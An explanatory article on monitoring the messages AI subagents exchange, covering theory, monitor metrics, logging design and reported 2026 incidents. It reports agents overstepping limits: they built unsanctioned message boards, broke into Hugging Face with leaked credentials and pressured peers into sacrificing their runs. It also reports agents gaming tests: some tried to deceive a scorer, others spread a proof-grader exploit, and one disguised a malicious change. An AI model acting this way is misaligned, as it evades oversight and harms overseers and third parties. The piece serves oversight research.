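# Monitoring the Messages That AI Subagents Send One Another

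## What subagents say to one another and why it might reveal their thinking

Some AI systems that look like a single assistant are groups of language models working on one job. One model, the orchestrator, divides the task, instructs the others and collects their results. The others, called subagents, are instances of an AI model that each handle one limited piece of the task and usually end when they finish it. The agents coordinate through message traffic, meaning everything they pass to one another: instructions, replies, messages between peers, and notes or files that one agent leaves for another.

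If subagents write to one another in ordinary language, both people and software can read their messages. Some researchers have concluded that these systems do much of their thinking in the messages, so a developer who reads them could catch a bad plan before any agent acts on it. This is appealing because the arithmetic inside a large model is very hard to interpret, and English sentences are usually much easier. But it works only to the extent that the agents put their thinking into the messages.

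A sanctioned channel is a route that the system's builders provided for messages. An unsanctioned channel is a route that agents use to communicate although nobody provided it for that purpose. A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while it works out what to do. A transcript records one agent's inputs, actions and outputs during a run, along with its chain of thought if the developer keeps it. A message monitor is a program, model or person that reads agents' messages and flags what needs attention.

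### How a task becomes messages

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses this pattern in its Research feature, where a lead agent coordinates the work and delegates parts of it to specialized subagents that run in parallel. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the company as saying that the lead agent has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. Early versions started 50 subagents for a simple query, and the agents distracted one another with too many updates.

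Each subagent then works in its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, that window starts without the earlier conversation unless the subagent is a "fork" of it. Whatever the subagent looks up stays in that window and only its final message goes back to the main conversation, so a subagent can read dozens of files and return a short summary. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents.

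Once a subagent that keeps no memory finishes its run, other agents can use only the findings it put in its reply or a file, even if the developer has kept a transcript. Lead agents can lose information too. The one in Anthropic's Research system saves its plan to an external memory at the start, because the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). So the design encourages agents to put their thinking into writing, but a subagent whose job is to spare the orchestrator the details will leave most of them out.

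### An example with invoices

Suppose an orchestrator has to decide which of a firm's 60 supplier invoices for March to pay. It starts three subagents, one each for prices, deliveries and payment details. The example is invented, but its messages are ordinary.

| From and to | Message | Reasoning that never enters a message |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to all three subagents | "Check the 60 invoices in the March folder. Prices: compare with contracts. Deliveries: find a receipt for each. Payments: compare bank accounts with the supplier register. Report exceptions briefly." | The firm paid one supplier twice in February. Splitting by type of check is quicker than splitting by supplier, although no subagent will then examine an invoice as a whole. |
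| Payment subagent to price subagent | "Invoice 42 gives a new bank account. Is its price normal?" | A new account can be a sign of fraud. A high price would make fraud likelier. |
| Price subagent to payment subagent | "No. It is 30% above contract." | There are two price lists. The newer one applies. |
| Price subagent to orchestrator | "Invoices 17 and 42 are above contract price. The other 58 carry a price listed in the contract." | Invoice 23 uses the bulk price for 500 units, and the order was for 480. The difference is too small to mention. |
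| Delivery subagent to orchestrator | "I found a receipt for all 60 invoices." | Four scans are too faint to show what arrived. The instruction asks only for a receipt. Mentioning the scans would mean a second round of work, so leave them out. |
| Payment subagent to orchestrator, with a copy in a shared file | "59 accounts match the register. Hold invoice 42 until someone phones the supplier." | Two more accounts looked wrong at first, because the register misspells the suppliers' names. |

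The orchestrator pays 58 invoices and puts numbers 17 and 42 on hold. Someone who reads all the messages can follow how the suspicion about invoice 42 grew, because two subagents each had half of the evidence and could combine it only in words. The same reader learns nothing about invoice 23 or the four faint scans, and the firm pays all five.

None of the replies is false. The price subagent's reply is a bland message, which contains nothing false but leaves out what a reviewer would need to know. The delivery subagent's reply is strategically bland because the subagent left information out deliberately. A reviewer couldn't tell from the text alone which omission was deliberate. A faithful message would have truthfully reported the task-relevant considerations that influenced its sender.

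### The argument, and where it stops

The case for learning about a system's thinking from its messages rests on four premises:

1. Agents can influence one another only through the channel.
2. The channel carries only natural language.
3. Someone records and reviews everything that passes through it.
4. The words mean what they appear to mean.

If all four conditions hold, a reviewer would be able to see anything one agent does that affects what another does. That would be very useful, because a scheme that needs several subagents, each with a part of it, would have to appear in the record.

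Any of the four conditions can fail. The price subagent might rename a file in the March folder and the payment subagent might act on the new name, which would make the folder an unsanctioned channel. Builders might let models exchange their internal numerical states instead of words, which is called latent communication. A firm might log every message but have no person or machine read the log. Or two models might come to use "checked" and "verified" as a private code. This would be steganography, which means hiding one message inside another that looks innocent.

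But suppose none of this happens. The delivery subagent influenced the orchestrator only through its reply, which was in English, was recorded and read by a person, and meant what it appeared to mean. The reviewer still doesn't know about the scans, because the premises only guarantee that the reviewer can see what agents share, and the subagent never shared this information. A lie could also meet all these conditions, since a false sentence can have a plain meaning. The reviewer would then have a record of the lie but not of the subagent's decision to tell it.

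Monitoring is also harder when subagents are copies of one model, because they may make the same decision without communicating. Three subagents with similar instructions may separately conclude that reporting trouble only makes more work. The record would then contain three clean reports and correctly show no coordination.

Agents can also cause harm that none of them considered. If holding invoice 17 pushes a small supplier into bankruptcy, the four agents may never have thought of that possibility, in a message or in private. A critic of one early proposal for reading models' reasoning argued that a system can do great damage as a side effect of some other project, so an overseer who only looks for bad thoughts in the text will miss it. The overseer would have to work out the consequences independently.

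Side effects of that sort need a different remedy. But the gap left by private reasoning would close if each piece of work were too small for a subagent to work out anything dangerous while doing it. Much of the idea's history consists of attempts to make this fifth premise true, or to argue that it already is.

### Where the idea came from

The non-profit Ought tried to make reasoning observable by limiting how long each person worked. Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2018), the transcript of a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller, describes a tree of "workspaces", each with one question and one person assigned to it. The person can reply, make notes on a scratchpad or ask sub-questions, which go to other people in workspaces of their own. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. If nobody has more than, say, 15 minutes, then in Ought's phrase there is "no unobserved latent state" that builds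 up over time. Ought described this as combining small contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". It planned to record what people did in the workspaces and train machines to imitate it, so that developers could supervise the steps of the reasoning as well as the answers.

Ought meant to record actions inside each workspace, including scratchpad edits, as well as messages. Plain text was too limited for many tasks, because nobody can paste a whole book into a question, so Ought let messages contain pointers to other messages or bodies of data. A short message can therefore refer to a large amount of material, and a reviewer who reads only the message's text will miss it. The time limit created another difficulty. Stuhlmüller said in the talk that he did not know how to split up problems for which people normally learn new concepts over weeks, such as an exercise from the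 middle of a mathematics textbook. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* later studied the same isolation in language models, using "factored decomposition", in which the model answers each subquestion in a new context.

Paul Christiano, a member of Ought's board, wanted messages to be short for a different reason. His aim was security, and readability was a by-product. His *Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. A misleading argument or a blackmail threat might do this, and the corrupted agent could then pass the attack on to others. His remedy was to let each overseer see only inputs from a limited set, small enough that one could hope to verify that none of them is an attack. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) calls this low-bandwidth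 oversight and reports Christiano's guess that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. In typical English, those sizes correspond to messages of about 10 and 38 words, so the price subagent's 18-word reply to the orchestrator would fall in between. A major drawback is that an overseer limited to such short inputs can no longer use the tacit knowledge that people bring to a task when they see the whole of it.

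In a post of 3 August 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", which means making a language model think out loud and overseeing that reasoning. The proposal needed tests of whether the written reasoning is authentic, models that pass the tests, and tools that scan the reasoning before the model's output leads to any action. Lanham mainly had a single model's reasoning in mind, but a commenter on the post guessed that several different models would find it much harder to conspire if they could communicate only in readable text. The commenter added that they might still manage it by hiding a code in the text, or by writing openly and counting on there being too much text for anyone to read.

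Fabien Roger's *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023) argued that the fifth premise might come true without anyone arranging it, at the smallest possible scale. A language model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through the layers of its network. The number of steps it can take one after another in that pass is roughly the number of its layers, which Roger expected to stay below 2,000 for models before 2030. A person needs minutes to devise a complex deception, which at about a millisecond per neuron firing comes to more than 100,000 steps in sequence. A model that needs more steps than it has layers can get them by writing tokens and reading them back:

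serial steps ≈ number of layers × number of tokens written

Even if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens gives a model 400 times as many steps as a single forward pass. Roger concluded that a plan to defeat humanity would not fit into one pass, so the model would have to write parts of it down.

Roger estimated that if AI able to automate all cognitive tasks arrives before 2030, there is about a 20% chance that the hypotheses hold. According to the post, they could fail if heavy use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) gives models a private language more efficient than English, or if new architectures allow many more internal steps. Even if the hypotheses hold, Roger did not think such systems would be safe by default.

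If the argument is sound, a dangerous plan gets written down somewhere, but not necessarily in a message, because "text" in Roger's sense includes both the prompts that models send one another and the chains of thought they write for themselves. A subagent that can write 4,000 tokens to itself before it sends a nine-word reply has ample room to work something out alone, so anyone who monitors messages has to consider chains of thought too. Roger's sketch of a safe system is stricter than a rule about messages. In it, models prompt other models in English that contains exactly the information a human reader would extract, every part of the system is too dumb to plan an escape from supervision, and on critical tasks independent teams of people inspect each piece of text before the next model receives it.

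Peter Hrosso proposed capping language models at the size of the largest then in existence and building specialists at about human level that would talk to one another in natural language. The group might become superhuman, but people could read the messages between its members and intervene in them. Hrosso conceded that this did not deal with deception or steganography. He thought both would be harder, because a hidden message has to be much smaller than the text that hides it, and because a computer science specialist that invented a code would struggle to teach it to a biology specialist. The second reason assumes narrow training, so it doesn't apply to a system whose subagents are all copies of one general model.

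### Drexler's case for reading the plan

Eric Drexler supports dividing work among AI systems but doesn't think they must communicate in human language. In his "open agency" model, some systems propose plans, others evaluate them, people choose, and further systems carry out the chosen plan in stages that can be revised. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* interprets the looser version of this model as one where the parts communicate only in English. When a commenter objected that models talking in human language would start to encode things human readers can't see, Drexler agreed that the form of language is no guarantee against this. He also saw strong advantages in replacing words with embeddings, the lists of numbers in which models represent meaning.

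Drexler sees a strong case for accepting unreadable exchanges among the models that develop and test proposals. He argues that natural language isn't enough for design and analysis even among human engineers, who also rely on software tools. But a plan of action is still legible at a basic level because it has to call for concrete actions, and evaluators can favour the proposals whose explanations survive scrutiny. Drexler also wants any memory that persists between tasks to be open to audit where possible. He counts the study of what systems communicate among the research priorities, but would not make safety depend on understanding those communications.

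He has a good point in the invoice example, where the plan is to pay 58 invoices and hold two. An independent evaluator with access to the March folder could open the receipts and find the faint scans, whatever language the subagents had used, while even a careful reading of their messages would not have revealed them.

Drexler's arrangement runs into trouble when nobody can check a plan against a folder. A readable plan shows what will happen next, but not why the proposers preferred it to the alternatives, and proposers that can exchange anything they like might settle together on whatever the evaluators tend to approve. Whether his arrangement is the better one therefore depends on whether reviewers can judge a plan on its merits. If they can, it takes less work and is probably better. But when a plan is too long or too technical to judge that way, the reasons behind it are some of the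 best evidence available, and his arrangement would allow those reasons to be unreadable.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Whatever a monitor reads, it will miss some harm and raise some false alarms. Three measures describe how often. Suppose the invoice system sends 1,000 messages in a year, 10 harmful and 990 harmless, and a monitor flags 8 of the harmful ones and 99 of the harmless ones.

- Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the monitor flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
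- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 99 of 990, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.

Because harmful messages are rare, the same monitor can catch most of them and still be wrong more than nine times out of ten when it raises an alarm. High recall alone is also easy to achieve, since a monitor that flags all 1,000 messages has a recall of 100%, but people still have to read every message.

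The recall a monitor needs depends on the stakes, and it can be very high. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* describes a hypothetical system that produces one deceptive plan an hour for ten years, with an 8% chance that at least one gets past the monitor. That is about 87,600 plans, so the monitor can miss roughly one in a million. The risk is lower if developers learn from the plans they catch. If each deceptive plan leads to a correction that lengthens the wait for the next one by 1%, the system produces about 700 plans in ten years, and the chance that at least one gets past the monitor falls to 0.06%.

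## What agents wrote on message boards in 2026

A monitor's error rates matter only if somebody runs the monitor and acts on what it flags. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, spent weeks sharing plans on message boards that nobody had provided. The people who could have stopped them either weren't reading the boards or saw them and let them continue. These agents were supposed to be working alone, so the boards were unsanctioned channels, which makes the case an odd test of the argument for reading subagents' messages. It is still useful because the messages were candid and most of them survive.

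Two accounts appeared in August 2026, a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. For the METR report, two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had access to the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought, nearly all from 7 July or later. Information about the earlier period comes mostly from OpenAI's own statements.

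### From one note to an outage

On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory, an internal store from which OpenAI's agents fetched software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. They could do this without breaking into anything because the shared login OpenAI had given them for fetching packages also let them leave files.

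By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the board. Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and instances of the forbidden internet access, but the agents continued writing to one another.

A month later, agents were using the board during ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about activity on the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

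The alarm worked, and the responders' diagnosis was correct but incomplete, but the decision that followed was wrong. Between 26 June and 4 July, agents used the board to share commands, the results of running them, and credentials. Anyone who had kept reading would have had good reason to reconsider that decision. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

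Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory, which stopped working. Responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in the next day and took it offline. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased every message on the board, and on 7 July it let the cyber evaluations resume. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand that the agents had a board, or why their communication mattered. The clean-up addressed a software vulnerability but not the agents' habit of writing to one another.

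### The board of 8 July

OpenAI then started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Most or all of the others were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

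Late on 8 July one agent decided that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could create folders in the new copy of Artifactory and that other agents would see their names, so it created a folder whose name was a request for ideas. Three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder of this board didn't know that some agents had started a smaller one about five hours earlier. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

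The agents wanted a passing score. An agent completes an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that serves as proof of a successful attack, and within hours the agents on the board had a way to work out the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face went into projects to get past this second check. OpenAI had never put the check in place, and METR believes an agent could have submitted its worked-out flag and passed.

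About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the founder and a much larger compute budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent became the board's main organiser. The board kept one agent's work available after its run ended and let hundreds of other agents build on it.

Agents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. On 11 July agents broke into the company's production systems. By that afternoon about 700 were taking part, and roughly 60% of the traffic on the board concerned the attack. METR looked at the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and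 found that over 90% joined, though some may have done so only briefly. Many runs ended all at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the main board, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in the company's own infrastructure. The alert didn't come from anyone reading the board. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI stopped the evaluations and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

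### What a reader would have learned

The messages look strange because they run words together in capitals and use a lot of private shorthand, but METR could work out what most of the important ones meant. A few of them, translated into ordinary English, show how much a reader could learn from them.

| What the message said | What a reader could have concluded |
|---|---|
| An agent asks for ideas because the bug it is supposed to use leads nowhere. | Supposedly isolated agents are in contact, and OpenAI may have set an impossible task. |
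| The organiser gives another agent one part of an investigation into the systems around the test and lists the parts to leave to others. | Agents are dividing up an attempt to get at the test's own machinery. |
| An agent asks whether a new technique can fake the output that shows a captured flag. | Agents intend to deceive the scorer. |
| An agent posts working credentials for other people's Hugging Face accounts. | Agents can now act against an outside company. |
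| An agent tells a hesitant peer that its score is already lost and that its test would save hundreds, and asks it to "honor commit". | One agent is pressing another to throw away its own run. |
| An agent wants to email the owner of a private dataset and asks its team for consent or a veto. It receives a veto. | Agents see some limits, but they ask one another for permission. |

The posted credentials are the best evidence that reading the messages could have prevented harm. By METR's reconstructed times, the agent found them at about 09:40 on 10 July and posted them at once. Roughly 19 hours after the post, an agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server without authorization, and about 30 hours after it, one ran its own commands there. Anyone who read and understood the message when it was posted would have had most of a day to warn the company.

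A reader of the board could probably have found the leaders too. The organiser sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with the organiser.

Agents pressured their peers because some experiments were likely to crash the agent that ran them or ruin its task beyond repair. The organiser therefore appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left. Agents that had already seen a worked-out flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them, and the recruiters argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. One volunteer got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another was unsure about giving up its very large remaining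 budget, but agreed after its peers wrote "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW".

The messages were good evidence of what the agents were trying to do but much poorer evidence about their environment, because even candid messages can be wrong. Agents confidently predicted when their machines would next restart, and the predictions failed. A reader who believed the messages would also have thought that OpenAI had a scorer reading the transcripts.

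The agents were not candid with everyone. One agent gained access to a private Hugging Face repository, submitted a malicious change and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics". METR found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. The most likely explanation for their frankness on the board is that they thought of it as a place for peers. The incident is no reason to expect the same frankness from agents that know a monitor is reading.

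No agent told a person what was going on. METR searched the transcripts for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. One agent that found a private key in a log called for urgent containment, but it posted the warning on the message board, where OpenAI would have seen it only if someone at the company had been reading.

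### How the habit arose

OpenAI trains its leading models to share work with subagents through a sanctioned collaboration tool. OpenAI believes that the research model carried this habit into situations where the tool was switched off. In rare cases during training, an agent wrote a note in a shared system, either as a memory aid or to test whether the system worked. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and used the same place to collaborate, which training then reinforced.

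OpenAI reviewed chains of thought from one of the training runs that produced the model to see how unauthorized communication developed. Its overall frequency stayed about the same throughout the run, but more serious cases, such as agents passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted incidents would have missed this increase.

The company also says that the model was in training while agents had the unintended board and internet access. If so, besides compromising a few training tasks, the notes that an internal team noticed in May may have given the model practice at what it did in July.

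Hard tasks gave the agents a reason to use the board. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

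The figures on unsolved tasks are strong evidence about why agents turned to the board. The explanation of where they got the idea has weaker support. It rests on OpenAI's own rereading of its training records, METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and neither account compares the model with one trained without the collaboration tool. The explanation is still plausible. If it is right, training that makes agents good at sharing work over a monitored channel may also make them quicker to improvise an unmonitored one.

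### A public wiki, read from outside

Unlike the Hugging Face investigators, who also had chains of thought, another group had only the agents' messages. Reuters reported that in late August, researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorized agent behaviour when they found a German-language wiki for programmers full of posts by AI agents. The wiki was 25 years old and had received 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers' report, collusion.wiki, covers about 18,000 posts under more than 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves.

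The agents were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. Each had a series of questions to look up, usually five. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a long break, and then about a minute for a later question that it hadn't seen before. Many agents got identical questions, so an agent that had answered one could help another that was still waiting. The first posts, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. On 16 June the agents began to address one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits in the next seven days. They asked for answers, pooled results and exchanged ways around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrator started deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup page with a name beginning with ZZZ.

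The researchers could reconstruct the format of the task, the way the agents cheated on it and much of the timetable from the text alone. They identified the agents as OpenAI's from the names, many of which referred to OpenAI, and from server logs, which showed that 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. They couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or a test. They say that chains of thought would probably have given them much more evidence about the agents' motives and strategy. Someone who read only the invoice subagents' messages would have faced much the same limits.

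OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). The company told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face case. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers have since found more public sites that agents had used this way.

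Someone at OpenAI seems to have read the wiki while it was still busy. The server logs show visits from employees' addresses from 21 June, and on 22 June the posts nearly stopped. The researchers think this was probably because OpenAI stepped in. If so, staff shut down the improvised board about a day after first visiting it. On 27 June, other staff looked at another improvised board and let the run continue. The posts on the wiki were no more alarming than what agents were writing in Artifactory. Whether the messages did any good depended on who saw them and what that person thought they called for.

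### DeepMind's mathematics agents

OpenAI's agents had to improvise their message boards, but agents in a Google DeepMind experiment had sanctioned channels from the start, and problems still spread through them. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026), and Clark outlines its design in issue 472 of *Import AI*, his newsletter on AI research. The researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements, ranging from simple problems to open conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send one another direct messages and consult a shared library, which automatically received every proof the system accepted. They could also send complaints and bug reports to the organisers. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the organisers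 would detect it.

The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the grader looked for forbidden keywords, compared parts of the code and confirmed that the proof compiled, but didn't fully check whether it proved the intended statement. The agents correctly solved 37 problems in just under an hour. Then one of them found that it could redefine symbols inside its submission to turn a hard statement into a trivial one. The fake proofs went into the library, where other agents could study the method, and some agents passed it on in direct messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems.

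Clark gives the researchers' breakdown of the 100 agents. Nine used the trick readily. Five hesitated and then gave in, often after losing problems to peers that had solved them with a fraction of the effort by cheating. Sixty-two never noticed, because the episode was over so quickly. The other 24 refused to cheat and objected. One of them filed formal bug reports and announced that it would stop proving things until the organisers restored integrity. Another posted on the public board that it had found and reported the exploit, and called the conference "a sham". Several suggested technical fixes to the grader.

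None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody was watching the feedback channel while the agents worked, and the agents that objected had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library. As The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* points out, the paper is a case study and the researchers hadn't set out to test for cheating, so the percentages are weak evidence of how other agents would behave.

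Still, two dozen of DeepMind's agents objected, many of them openly, and none of OpenAI's alerted a person. DeepMind's agents had somewhere to send a complaint, while some of OpenAI's saw no way to report anything, which may have contributed to the difference. But the models, training and tasks were all different too, so the comparison can't show whether it did.

The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes the researchers' argument that depriving agents of legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels", and that developers should offer attractive, monitored channels instead. The advice is sensible, and events at OpenAI lend it some support, but the experiment doesn't test it because there was no comparison group of agents without the channels.

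A reader of these messages may have little time to act. The message about Hugging Face credentials left most of a day for a warning. DeepMind's agents went from discovering the trick to the last of the 71 problems in less than half an hour, and the objections came partway through. To save any of the problems, someone would have had to read the objections as they arrived, believe them and have the authority to halt the run immediately.

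## Recording every channel that subagents can use

Nobody can act on a message that wasn't recorded. Even with OpenAI's cooperation, METR's investigators needed three visits to get most of what the July agents had written and done, partly because the agents had used channels that weren't supposed to exist. A developer who wants to rely on subagents' messages has to find the channels between agents in advance, decide which to allow, log what passes along them, and check how much the log misses.

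### Finding the routes

One agent can influence another whenever it can change something that the other can observe. If W(A) is the set of things agent A can change and R(B) is the set of things agent B can observe, there is a route from A to B when the two sets overlap:

W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

A developer can identify many of these channels from the agents' permissions, without guessing which ones the agents will think of. In the invoice system, the price subagent can rename files in the March folder and the payment subagent can list the folder's contents, so file names are a channel even if neither agent has ever used them to communicate. Permissions can mislead, though, because in some services a request to read something leaves a trace that others can see. According to METR, before any of OpenAI's agents tried to communicate, they could already see which software packages other agents were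 fetching.

For the invoice system, the list might look like this:

| Route | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The orchestrator's task for each subagent | Allow and log |
| Returned results | Each subagent's final reply | Allow and log |
| Peer messages | The payment subagent's question about invoice 42 | Allow and log |
| Shared files and memory | The March folder and the shared file of findings | Make the folder read-only. Log every change to the findings. |
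| Common services | The supplier register, a search tool, a package store | Give each subagent its own copy. Where that is impossible, log every request. |
| The outside world | Websites, email, outside accounts | Block writing and log reading |

Closing a route can keep subagents from combining what they find. Without peer messages, the two subagents might never have connected the new bank account with the high price on invoice 42. But every open route adds to what somebody has to record and read, so a sensible default is to close any route that the task doesn't need.

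Common services are the hardest row to get right, because they exist for other purposes and offer many places to put text. The July agents also left messages elsewhere in the same package store, including in labels attached to stored items, and passed files through outside services. METR searched the transcripts for such alternatives but missed the labels, which it found in a separate search for agents that had tried to delete messages. The first version of a developer's list will probably be incomplete.

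One easy check is to compare a service's contents with its purpose. The part of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages. After a first inspection, METR's impression was that fewer than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use. Anyone who had opened that part of the store could have seen that something was wrong without understanding any of the messages.

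A full list of channels is possible only if one organisation controls all the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes that case from shared environments, where several organisations agree on rules, and open ones, which have no central authority. If a firm's agent asked a supplier's agent about the supplier's bank account, the firm could log both sides of that conversation but not what the supplier's agent told anyone else.

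### What each entry needs

The log entry for one of the peer messages might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Sender | Price subagent, run 3107 |
| Recipient | Payment subagent, run 3108 |
| Time | 2 April 2026, 09:14:22 UTC |
| Parent task | Orchestrator run 3105: decide which March invoices to pay |
| Full text | "No. It is 30% above contract." |

The text alone is nearly useless because "it" could refer to any of 60 invoices. The other fields let a reviewer find the question the text answers.

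The logging software should fill in the sender field, because agents may call themselves anything. METR's investigators mistook the name of the July board's organiser for a project phase until their third visit. The agents may have had similar trouble. On 13 July, 19 of them posted cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day they had signed about 430 messages, which let readers check who had written them. OpenAI lists agent identity among the security measures for its own long-running agents.

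The **recipient** of a direct message is simple to record. But any agent may read a shared file, perhaps days later, so the log needs a separate entry each time an agent reads it. METR relied heavily on tracing messages to both the agents that wrote them and those that read them.

Recording a timestamp with each action avoids having to estimate the times later. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. When METR tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

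**Parent task.** Subagents can start subagents of their own, so a reviewer needs to know which agent started which. The multi-agent mode of OpenAI's Responses API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models, records this neatly in each agent's name. According to OpenAI's documentation, the name is a path that contains the agent's ancestry, such as /root/reviewer/tester. The log should also connect automated messages to the run that set them up. In METR's sample, one agent's background process sent a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript broke off.

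The log has to keep the full text of each message, not just a summary or a file name. The July board's 1.2 million message entries contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Most of the files were also compressed, so a reader had to reassemble and decompress them first. If a message points to a file, the log has to keep the file as it was when the message was sent.

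### Why a log of the sanctioned channel isn't enough

OpenAI meant the July agents to work in isolation, so a log of their sanctioned messages to one another would have been empty. Anyone relying on that log would have seen no coordination, even when the board was busiest.

A log can prove that agents coordinated, but not that it captured all their coordination. That depends on the first premise of the case for reading messages, which is that agents can influence one another only through the monitored channel. Evidence for this premise has to come from permissions, network blocks and searches of other places where agents could communicate. Agents with something to hide have a reason to use those other places, so the sanctioned channel may well carry their least suspicious messages.

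A developer can still make a more modest claim by stating which routes were open and logged, stating which were closed, and estimating what share of the traffic found so far is in the log.

### Estimating how much is missing

METR worked backwards from messages to the runs that produced them. It drew 100 messages at random from the main board for 7 to 13 July, excluding files. For each message, an AI agent searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that produced it.

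The search found the exact action for 93 messages. It found the agent but not the action for another six, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a reset of the agent's machine had wiped that part. It couldn't find an author for the last one. METR concluded that agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

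A sample of 100 can support the first figure, though only just. Suppose agents outside the set had written 5% of the messages. The chance of drawing at most one of theirs would have been

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037,

or about 4%. So the true share is probably above 95%, but the sample alone can't show that it is well above. The second figure is looser. With 93 exact matches out of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

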